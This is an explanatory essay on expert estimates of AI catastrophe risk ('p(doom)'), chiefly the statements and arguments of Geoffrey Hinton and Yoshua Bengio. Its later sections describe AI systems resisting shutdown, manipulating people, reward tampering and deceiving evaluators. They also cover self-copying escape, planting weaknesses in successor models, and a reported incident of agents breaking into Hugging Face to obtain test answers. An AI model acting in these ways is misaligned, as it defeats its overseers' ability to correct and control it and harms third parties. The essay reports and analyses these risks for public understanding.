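# Expert opinion on the risk of AI catastrophe, and the comparison with asteroid impact

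## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or do other irreparable damage to humanity's prospects. The idea had been in the news before, notably in 2023, but reached the front pages in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Insiders call such an estimate a p(doom), a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described as "suddenly mainstream" that month. The p stands for probability, but people use "doom" to mean different outcomes.

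Published estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Part of that range reflects real disagreement about what AI will do, and part comes from people using the same term for different questions. It helps to identify which question each expert is answering before comparing their estimates with each other or with the odds of an asteroid strike.

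### The researchers at the centre of the dispute

Three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award are often cited in debates about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 and warned that the technology was growing more dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, now works on AI designs meant to avoid the danger. Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time of the award and later founded AMI Labs, thinks the risk is tiny.

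The prize was the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal connections, and today's chatbots run on them. The idea of reaching AI this way was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. The three kept working on it despite others' doubts, and their method eventually prevailed.

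Hinton and Bengio call AI a threat to human survival and LeCun disagrees, but all three understand how the technology works, so ignorance on one side can't explain the split. The Turing Award they shared is still a limited credential here, because it honours their work on making neural networks learn, and predicting what very capable networks, or the companies and governments that own them, will do is a different skill.

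### What counts as doom

The worst outcome is extinction, the death of all humans, and it is also the hardest to make a case for. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why no group of survivors would last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence of AI's potential to cause severe disruption supports a much weaker claim.

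Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. This could happen without anyone dying. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems until they could not realistically take them back, and they might live in material comfort throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki add another outcome, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which humans remain alive but can never rebuild a viable future.

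"Existential catastrophe" covers all of these. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition a reader quotes in the discussion under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*. "Catastrophe" on its own is wider and includes any harm on the scale of a large part of humanity or civilisation, even if the survivors recover. Since catastrophe includes extinction, a consistent person's probability of catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it may be many times higher.

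People rarely say which outcome they mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that "doom" generally includes extinction, disempowerment and collapse, while Shendruk defines it as extinction only in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The meaning of "x-risk" also varies. It is usually short for existential risk, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers states in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he uses it to mean only extinction by AI.

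Another reader of King's essay illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction. But Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress, so the two nearly agree about what will happen. They come away believing they disagree about the facts, and never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether that future is acceptable. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can also give the same number while one pictures mass death and the other a slow loss of influence in which everyone lives quite well, and that measures to prevent one might do little about the other.

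### Two routes

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* makes the usual distinction between two ways catastrophe might happen, which are people turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it.

In misuse, the AI may work exactly as its user intends, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or bring down a country's infrastructure. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

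A machine might resist correction because being switched off would interfere with its goal. A system can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run and gaining resources, so self-preservation and power are useful even for goals unrelated to either. This argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think such subgoals are likely to emerge whatever goal the system starts with. Sienicki and Sienicki are more guarded. They say that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

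The two routes can also combine. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody might deliberately release a self-preserving system, for profit or out of malice, and that companies in a hurry might do so carelessly. Readers of a p(doom) need to know whether the speaker counted both routes, because someone thinking only of rogue machines will tend to give a lower figure than someone who also counts a war that AI made more destructive.

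Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, tried in 2023 to give separate answers to the separate questions. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out his guesses:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

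By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths in a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as worse wars or terrorism. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, that same 9%, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future. He could honestly answer "what's your p(doom)?" with any of the three figures in the table. In the same year Futurism's *AI Caramba* quoted him at 10–20% for a takeover with many or most humans dead, while other headlines gave his probability of "doom" as 50%. These figures can differ without his having changed his mind or been misquoted.

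None of these figures is strictly a probability of extinction, since the death of most humans leaves survivors. Even Christiano, who was trying to be careful, on one line calls his 9% the probability that most humans die and on another calls it the probability of extinction.

### What a number needs before anyone can compare it

Anyone comparing two such numbers has to know four things about each: the outcome, the period, the condition, and whose judgement it is. The first two are ordinary good practice in forecasting. Harford recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tired of vague experts whom nobody held to account, began to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline and then wait. (With the death of all humans, as Harford remarks, waiting is not a wholly satisfactory method.)

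It is easy to lose track of the period a probability covers. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. King lists meanings of p(doom) that range from death within five to ten years to death within 80 to 200 years, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means death by AI at any time.

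Two people who both say "10%" can mean annual risks that differ tenfold if one is thinking of a decade and the other of a century. Suppose the risk were the same every year, though real AI risk is unlikely to be. A 10% risk over a decade would then be about 1% a year, and would build up to about 65% over a century. A 10% risk over a century would be only about 0.1% a year.

Conditions cause the most trouble, I think it is fair to say of the whole debate.

 

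A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another thing happens. Take a person who gives 50% to somebody building superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) by 2050, and 20% to extinction if somebody does. Leaving other routes aside, her overall probability is the product:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

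The vertical bar means "given". Her overall probability is 10%, but a journalist could truthfully quote her at either 20% or 10%. If she also thought there was a 1% chance that AI would cause extinction in the worlds without superintelligence, perhaps through an engineered plague, her overall probability would rise by 0.5 × 0.01, or half a percentage point.

People with very different beliefs can also arrive at the same overall probability. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance, and extinction a 90% chance if it comes, arrives at 9% overall. So does someone who gives superintelligence a 90% chance and extinction a 10% chance if it comes. Evidence of fast technical progress should worry the first person far more, because they think superintelligence would probably be deadly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) break p(doom) into four component probabilities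 for this sort of reason. They knew of no study that had asked experts for the components, so they had to use illustrative values.

The probability of catastrophe can depend on what people do about the danger. A reader of King's essay complains that a p(doom) stated without conditions sounds like a constant of physics, when the risk might be much lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter worries about asking experts how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. Some experts would give a far higher probability for that scenario than for the future they expect, and somebody will quote the higher number as their forecast.

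Knowing who gave a probability may not be enough to tell which judgement it expresses, because one person can have two. An engineer might conclude from her own reading of the arguments that the risk is 50%, then notice that equally able colleagues say 1%, and settle on 20% as her considered view. King lists this difference between an "inside view" and a final probability as one source of confusion.

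### Credence and frequency

Some probabilities are frequencies, which come from counting. More than a million of the world's about eight billion people die on the roads each year, and HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will artificial intelligence wipe us out?") gives the resulting risk as roughly 0.01% a year. This figure is crude, because a person's own risk depends on where she lives and how much she drives, but anyone with the same records will get the same figure, and better records will improve it.

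If a friend says she is 70% sure of getting a job, she is telling you how strongly she believes she will get it. This is called a credence. She didn't get the number by repeating the same interview many times and counting the offers, and another person with the same information could reasonably say 50%.

Every p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method of calculation either. Axios reports that Hinton, who has offered numbers himself, told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling". In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that readers tend to trust these percentages because percentages usually come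 from a tested method, which p(doom) estimates lack.

The missing record is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10% and 12%, but not to treat the risk as zero, because the record would be missing whether the danger were large or small. An estimate can still rest on better or worse arguments, and it is usually worth asking why one person says 1% and another says 50%.

### Medians and means

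Researchers commonly summarize a group's credences with the median or the mean, which can be very different. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers.

Suppose five people give the risk as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 12%. The median is 5% and the mean is 6%. If the last person changes her answer from 12% to 99%, the median is still 5%, because the middle answer hasn't changed. But the mean rises to 23.4%, more than twice as high as any of the other four answers.

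The median is a better guide to what a typical member of the group believes, but it would stay at 5% even if two of the five were nearly certain of disaster, which readers might want to know. The mean would reflect those two high estimates, but a single extreme answer can change it a lot. If newspapers used only one figure, one could report that these five people put the risk at 5% and another that they put it at 23%, without either making an arithmetic error. Careful surveys therefore give both figures, along with the spread of answers and the exact question, since the wording can also affect the answers.

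## What has Geoffrey Hinton said, and on what grounds?

Geoffrey Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. He has kept to that figure for about two years, even though he now expects very capable AI much sooner than he used to. In 2024 he admitted that he was privately much more pessimistic. Most people have encountered his warnings in reports that shortened or translated interviews he gave elsewhere, and these reports often left out the period or the outcome he was describing.

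### Leaving Google

Hinton gave two reasons for leaving Google in 2023. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that appears in German in t3n's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton*, that at 75 he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details. He also wanted to talk about safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, which he felt he couldn't do while the company was paying him. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had convinced him that machines were on the way to becoming much smarter than he had expected. He said it was sometimes as if aliens had landed and nobody had noticed because they spoke very good English.

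Hinton began and ended a Guardian interview of 5 May 2023 by insisting that he had left his employer on good terms. The blogger 원시 (2026) reposted the interview in *Geoffrey Hinton 인공지능의 선구자,제프리 힌튼은 왜 인공지능을 두려워하는가?*. Hinton described the danger cautiously in 2023, calling it "not inconceivable" that AI would end up wiping out humanity.

In October 2023, Hinton described to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* how people might lose control of AI. "They will be able to manipulate people," he said of AI systems (Fortune, 2024). He thought they would be good at it because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from all of Machiavelli. According to *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023), the aim would be to stop people from switching the systems off.

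### "Not really"

In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really," he answered, and gave a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction in the next 30 years. He replied "If anything" when Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, remarked that the figure was going up.

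The Guardian's headline said that Hinton had shortened the odds, which is a fair reading of his "if anything" but a poor one of his "not really". Headlines in other outlets went further. The Romanian article *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, which credits the Guardian, says in its headline that the risk "has risen to 20%", although the text gives the whole range. Jurnalul's *Omenirea ar putea să dispară în 10 ani!* ("Humanity could disappear in 10 years!"), which credits a news agency, cuts the period from 30 years to ten in its headline, though its second paragraph still mentions three decades.

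Hinton has gone from "one in ten" to "10 to 20%" and says he hasn't really changed his mind. He is probably telling the truth, because neither figure was precise enough for the difference to mean much.

### The shrinking timetable

Over the next two years, Hinton changed his mind about timing much more clearly than about the odds. In April 2025 he told CBS that AI was like a cute tiger cub, and that people should worry unless they knew it wouldn't turn on them (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). In August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed giving AI something like a mother's care for her baby, and said he regretted having worked only on making AI function and not on its safety.

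BBC *Newsnight* posted an interview with Hinton on 9 September 2026, a day after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing everybody, perhaps in as little as ten years. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his reply: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but said it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%. When Derbyshire repeated the claim back to him, he answered "Yes", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

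Derbyshire supplied both the 10% and the decade when putting Evan Hubinger's estimate to Hinton. Hinton accepted 10% as reasonable, which is weaker than offering it as his own forecast, and he didn't address the words "greater than".

Hinton's estimate of 10% in a decade may not be an increase on his 2024 estimate of 10 to 20% over 30 years. It is higher than the 3.5 to 7% or so that would fall in the first ten years if the 2024 risk were spread evenly, but the takeover that worries him can only happen once AI is smarter than people. According to Infobae's Spanish account, he told *Newsnight* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now "perhaps 10 years, perhaps less". If he expects the dangerous period to start sooner, much of the risk could move into the first decade without changing the 30-year total.

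On 6 October, Hinton told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI would not and should not stop, but that governments might have only a year or two to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants developers to prove a powerful model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine. In Vienna that month, he rejected the label "doomer". He told reporters that some people deny the risk altogether, some put it at 99%, and "sensible people like me" think it is significant (reported in German in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*).

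Early in November, Hinton told the Guardian that humanity might have been better off without AI, and that an AI "Chernobyl" would come by the end of 2027. He meant a huge power cut or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week, not mass death. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* includes his remark that people could recover from it. He hopes it would make them pay attention.

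A few days later Paul Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, lectured in Toronto in a series named after Hinton. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" of an AI takeover. On 11 November Hinton said that he used to scare other people by talking about ten years, but now he goes to Christiano's lectures and hears that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called "terrifying". A post on X, included in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), claimed that Christiano had "convinced him". Hinton didn't say so in the words quoted, and he gave no new probability.

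Hinton said he would pass the message on to a group of government leaders that Friday. He spoke to the European Union's leaders in Dublin on 13 November. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said afterwards that he had set out "enormous risks" from "runaway AI", and Ireland's premier, Micheál Martin, said he had made a strong case for global regulation. Neither mentioned 18 months in the Press Association report that LBC published as *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*.

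Here are the main occasions on which Hinton has given or accepted a number:

| Occasion | Outcome | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, video | "The existential threat" | Not stated | "More than 50%" privately, 10–20% after allowing for others' views |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| 2025, *The Diary of a CEO* | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | 10–20% |
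| September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026, NDTV | Catastrophic harm | Not stated | 10–20% |
| November 2026, *Die Presse* | Humanity survives | Not stated | 80–90% |

The podcast figure comes from Uncut News' *Der „Pate der KI“ warnt vor superintelligenten Maschinen* and the Austrian one from Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*. An 80 to 90% chance of survival implies the same 10 to 20% risk, so the November headlines contained no new estimate. Hinton gives nearly the same range throughout, even though catastrophic harm should be more likely than extinction and 30 years should carry more risk than ten. If he recalculated the figure each time, he would probably get different answers. He seems to be using it as a fixed way of saying "seriously likely, and probably avoidable".

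### More than 50%, or 10 to 20%?

In the 2024 video, Hinton said he actually thought that "the risk is more than 50%", but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." The 10 to 20% was his attempt at a plausible figure that took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. The public normally hears this adjusted estimate rather than the higher one.

A made-up calculation shows how somebody could get from one to the other. Suppose Hinton's own figure is exactly 50%, and his peers' figure is 5%, which is about the median in the best-known surveys of AI researchers. He gives his own view 22% of the weight and theirs the remaining 78%:

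0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% = 11% + 3.9% ≈ 15%

The weights are invented for illustration, and Hinton has never published any. He would have to give his own view a weight of about 11% to arrive at 10%, and about 33% to arrive at 20%. Either way, he would be trusting other people's judgement far more than his own. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With the original weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds (even odds for himself, 1 to 19 for his peers) would give about 9%.

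Deferring like this makes sense when the others have seen the same evidence, thought about it as hard, and reached their answers independently. If two equally good doctors read a scan differently, both should become less confident when they compare notes. Deferring makes less sense when one person can point to another's mistake, or when the others have mostly copied each other. The result also depends on whose opinions are included, and Hinton's "everybody I know" is not a random sample of experts.

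Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20% already takes his colleagues' views into account, so a newspaper that averages it with their figures counts those views twice. Someone collecting independent judgements would want his figure of above 50% instead, although 10 to 20% is his best overall guess.

Hinton has called his estimate a "wild guess", and he told NDTV that 10 to 20% was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He told the Guardian in October that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes an interview in which he said you wouldn't get on a bus if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. He has made a similar comparison with a risky bus journey in Peru.

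The bus analogy is a good answer to people who think 10% is small, but a weaker guide to what to do, because Hinton doesn't want humanity to stay off the bus. He calls AI a wonderful technology and wants development to continue. His position is closer to demanding a brake inspection before the bus leaves, and the case for that depends on whether an inspection could find the fault.

Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objects to Hinton's number. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said on Ezra Klein's podcast (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Huang is right, and Hinton more or less agrees. But Huang has also put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, and Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. Hinton also pointed out that Nvidia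 profits from rapid development. That is a reason to check Huang's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Hinton's reply also creates a difficulty for his own position. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, he needs some reason to think the danger is substantial before he can call 1% "very foolish", and that reason has to come from his arguments about how AI would behave.

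### The argument for losing control

Hinton has never laid these arguments out as a formal proof, but across the interviews they fit together roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI that is smarter than people, and less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
2. Digital minds can copy themselves and share what they learn, so their lead would grow.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and gain control.
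4. Companies won't slow down for safety unless somebody makes them.

Hinton often asks how many examples people know of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only example he gives is a baby controlling its mother. In December 2024 he compared future AI to an adult and humanity to a three-year-old.

One possible objection is that people often have power over others who are more intelligent. Ministers direct physicists, and shareholders hire and fire managers who understand the business far better than they do. Hinton can fairly reply that these people are all of one species and the gap in intelligence between them is tiny. A stronger objection is that none of his cases involves a mind designed by the less intelligent side. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it makes an infected dog bite because it evolved to act on the dog's brain. Babies influence their mothers'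 behavior for a similar reason. Control seems to depend on whether the less intelligent party can influence the other's motives, and engineers do shape the motives of the systems they train.

But they don't yet do it reliably. As Hinton said when introducing Christiano in Toronto, "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things." So I think the scarcity of examples is a reason to worry about a careless design, but little evidence about whether a careful one is possible.

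Hinton's most technical claim, about copying, explains the headline of his 2023 Guardian interview, in which he said that "we've discovered the secret of immortality" but that it is not for us. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are just numbers. Engineers can load the same numbers onto a thousand computers, give each copy different material to learn from, and then average the changes, so that every copy learns something from all the material. If a computer breaks, the numbers can run on another one. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher can pass on only what she can put into sentences.

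All this is true of current technology, but it doesn't follow that the copies would secretly share knowledge. Companies usually keep a model's connections fixed after release and decide when to retrain it. Identical copies also have identical weaknesses, so a safeguard that stops one may stop them all. Hinton cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They had set up communication through a message board that nobody intended for that purpose. This is good evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but they did it by passing messages, as people can, rather than by merging what they know.

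Hinton also relies on the familiar argument that survival and control are useful subgoals for almost any goal. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he put it briefly in 2023, saying that if AI systems become preoccupied with getting more control, we will have problems.

But a subgoal can be useful without being worth pursuing. A program with an hour to fix a spreadsheet gains almost nothing from seizing a data centre, and would probably fail at the spreadsheet if it tried. The argument is strongest for systems with large, open-ended goals and enough ability to make seizing power worthwhile. The agents in July were somewhere in between. They attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, so they did go after resources that no one had offered them, and for a fairly trivial goal. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el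 desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports that some critics think people like Hinton are reading human traits into software that only follows instructions. I don't find this very reassuring, because the agents weren't instructed to break into another company. Still, the attack fell well short of a takeover. According to the summary that opens 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the main things missing were agents that treated humans as obstacles and had the ambition to take over fully.

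Hinton's doubts about the companies have grown more personal. In 2024 he argued that the profit motive would not make large firms develop AI safely and that governments had to force them to do more safety research. By March 2026 he was complaining that they thought about short-term profits instead of the endgame (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). In November he told the Guardian that he believed Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but preferred the money. He can't know their motives, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because even a conscientious executive may carry on if she expects a less conscientious rival to overtake her.

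The best evidence against Hinton came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to pace frontier development, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Firms also have selfish reasons for caution, since customers won't want an agent that attacks strangers. But Amodei was asking for coordination because a company that slows down alone may lose its place, which is close to what Hinton has been saying. Hinton thinks governments could coordinate. He told *Newsnight* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war and that no country wants AI to replace people, but he worries about whether governments can act fast enough.

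Even if all of this is right, it only shows how we could lose control, and extinction is a further step. Hinton told *Newsnight* that AI could design biological viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", and that it would have plenty of other methods if it wanted us gone. He doesn't explain why any of these would kill everyone. An AI in control of the planet could presumably keep trying, but it would need a lasting reason to want everyone dead, and useful subgoals don't obviously provide one. The arguments support a serious risk of disempowerment better than they support a 10 to 20% risk of extinction.

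### Could AI care for us like a mother?

Hinton doubts that people can keep control of AI by force, so he would like it to protect them of its own accord. In a speech in Las Vegas in August 2025, he compared this to a mother's care for her baby. The mother is more capable, but the baby largely gets its way because she cares about it. If engineers could build that kind of care into AI, it might keep protecting people long after they had lost the power to force it to.

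An obvious objection is that he doesn't explain how to make an AI care about people. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, in animals whose genes survived only if their young did. Language models aren't under that pressure. Engineers can reward a model for behaving as if it cares, but a model that was only pursuing the reward would behave the same way for as long as someone was evaluating it.

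In Vienna, 14 months later, Hinton proposed something closer to a method. Developers currently train a model on everything, including material from psychopaths, and then use human feedback to suppress its bad tendencies, which he compared to covering a rusty car with nice paint. He suggested training AI on carefully chosen examples of good behaviour first, and showing it bad behaviour only once it could recognise it as bad. Researchers could test this by training two similar models on the same material in a different order and checking which behaves worse under pressure. A good result would be encouraging, but a model that can recognise bad behaviour won't necessarily avoid it.

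Hinton was still promoting the maternal idea in New York in the spring of 2026, where it started an argument among cognitive scientists, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). I have doubts about what happens if it works. A good mother overrules her baby whenever she thinks she knows better, and this is tolerable mainly because the baby will one day grow up and make its own decisions. In Hinton's version, humanity would stay the baby for good, and although we might be safe and even happy, we would still be disempowered.

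## What has Yoshua Bengio said, and on what grounds?

Yoshua Bengio no longer gives a p(doom). He says that nobody has the data to calculate one, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be too high. To reduce the risk, he wants to start from an AI that has no goals of its own, whereas Hinton hopes for AI that cares about people. In January 2026 Bengio said his work on AI without goals had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

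### Why he changed his mind

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Rob Wiblin, reminded Bengio that he had apparently called *Terminator*-style worries "ridiculous" in 2019. Bengio replied that the film did involve time travel, but he also admitted that he had known the argument about losing control of AI for more than a decade. He had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on it and heard it from his own student David Krueger. He told himself that the danger was so far off that people would enjoy the benefits of AI well before it arrived. He now thinks he believed this because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work.

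That belief became hard to keep after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio knew that neural networks were difficult to control, and he had children and a one-year-old grandchild. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" because he did not know how to solve the problem.

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is a dialogue between someone who sees no reason to worry and someone who does. He wrote it partly for himself, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), written after many debates with his friend Yann LeCun, Bengio answered a longer list of objections, including that superintelligence is impossible or far off, that it would be kind by nature, and that companies can regulate themselves.

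Bengio's explanation of his old mistake could also count against his present view, because people who work full time on AI safety want to feel good about their work too. When Wiblin complained to him that critics dismiss them both as having read too much science fiction, Bengio answered that people who want precaution have to address the arguments against it one by one and admit that they might be wrong.

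Wiblin recalled Bengio giving a p(doom) of 20% in a 2023 interview. Bengio didn't dispute it, but neither of them said which outcome or period it covered. The figure is similar to Hinton's 10 to 20%, but without those details they can't be assumed to be the same forecast. When asked whether his number had gone up or down, Bengio said he would "rather stay out of the p(doom) game". He said the probability could be small or large, and he would be unhappy with it "so long as it's not 10^-20", which is one in a hundred billion billion.

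### Why 1% would be enough

The 1% that Bengio often mentions is therefore a limit on the risk he would accept, not an estimate of it. At a conference in Montreal in 2024, he compared AI development to driving on a winding mountain road in fog. "There might be a precipice behind that fog," he said, adding that there wasn't enough scientific evidence to know either way (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). The comparison supports slowing down even when the probability of catastrophe is unknown.

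Written out as premises and a conclusion, his argument is roughly this:

1. Very capable AI could cause human extinction, or another disaster that is nearly as bad.
2. Nobody knows how likely that is. It might be 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and respected experts disagree.
3. These outcomes are so bad that even a 1% chance of them is unacceptable.
4. People can reduce the danger at a cost that is small compared with what they stand to lose.
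5. So they should act now, without waiting to find out the probability.

Bengio and colleagues call this the precautionary principle and point out that people have already applied it to risky biological research and proposals for engineering the climate.

The argument has a gap between its second and third premises, because a rule against 1% risks doesn't settle what to do if the true probability might be 0.1%. Bengio's remark about 10^-20 suggests that his real limit is far lower than 1%, but the lower he sets it, the more he needs to address the downsides of caution.

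The fog comparison makes caution look almost harmless, as it usually is for a driver with nowhere urgent to be, but a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital has a harder choice. Advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, in which case people would die because of a delay. Wiblin made a version of this objection. Bengio had said that AI approaching superintelligence should be about 99.999% safe, and Wiblin said he would settle for about 99% because AI would help to reduce other risks. Bengio replied that his figure referred only to deceptive behaviour by AI. The objection still applies to this narrower standard, because the world would have to wait until someone met it.

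His proposals are a better answer. He wants much more money for safety research, legal incentives such as liability, and a requirement that developers convince independent scientists that a system is safe. None of this means giving up AI in medicine. His most urgent request to companies is not to let an AI they can't trust design the next generation of AI. Holding back would be expensive for any company that did it alone, which is one reason he also wants treaties.

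A second objection is that reasoning like this could justify almost anything. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance that God exists. By the same logic, people should hand their wallets to a stranger who threatens to destroy the universe, since they can't be completely sure that he won't. Bengio responds in his 2024 essay by pointing to the evidence of rapid progress in AI. Bengio and colleagues add that many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%.

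So his reply to the Pascal objection is that the probability isn't tiny. This is a good reply, but it makes his argument depend on a rough estimate. He has to show that the risk is well above that of the stranger's threat, and for this he needs a believable account of how the catastrophe would happen. He doesn't have to show that catastrophe is likely, or choose between 1% and 50%.

### From goals to loss of control

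Bengio and colleagues published that account in 2025. It begins with agency, the ability to act on the world to achieve goals. A system that only answers questions needs little agency, but AI companies are now building agents, and Bengio thinks current training gives them goals that nobody chose.

One source of such goals is imitation. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and because people try to stay alive, the model may learn to act as if it wants to stay alive too. The other source is reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for getting results. Engineers can't describe the results they want without leaving loopholes, much as legislators can't write laws without them. Even with a perfect description, a system may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour during training but the wrong behaviour after release.

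In the extreme case, which researchers call reward tampering, the system takes over the mechanism that rewards it and then has a reason to stop people from regaining control. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that taking over the mechanism is the best strategy for maximising reward, if the system can manage it. But training often fails to find the best strategy, and every attempt that one leading AI developer had observed by then had failed.

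Deception makes these goals harder to remove. If developers would retrain a system for revealing an unwanted goal, the system could keep the goal by behaving well whenever they were watching. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models can already recognise tests and behave differently in them. This makes a good test result less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the models are hiding anything.

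An agent that also had strong hacking skills could copy itself onto many computers. If that happened, he told the World Economic Forum, "We could not just pull the plug". Even without escaping, an agent that a company used to write the code for later systems could plant hidden weaknesses that helped those systems escape.

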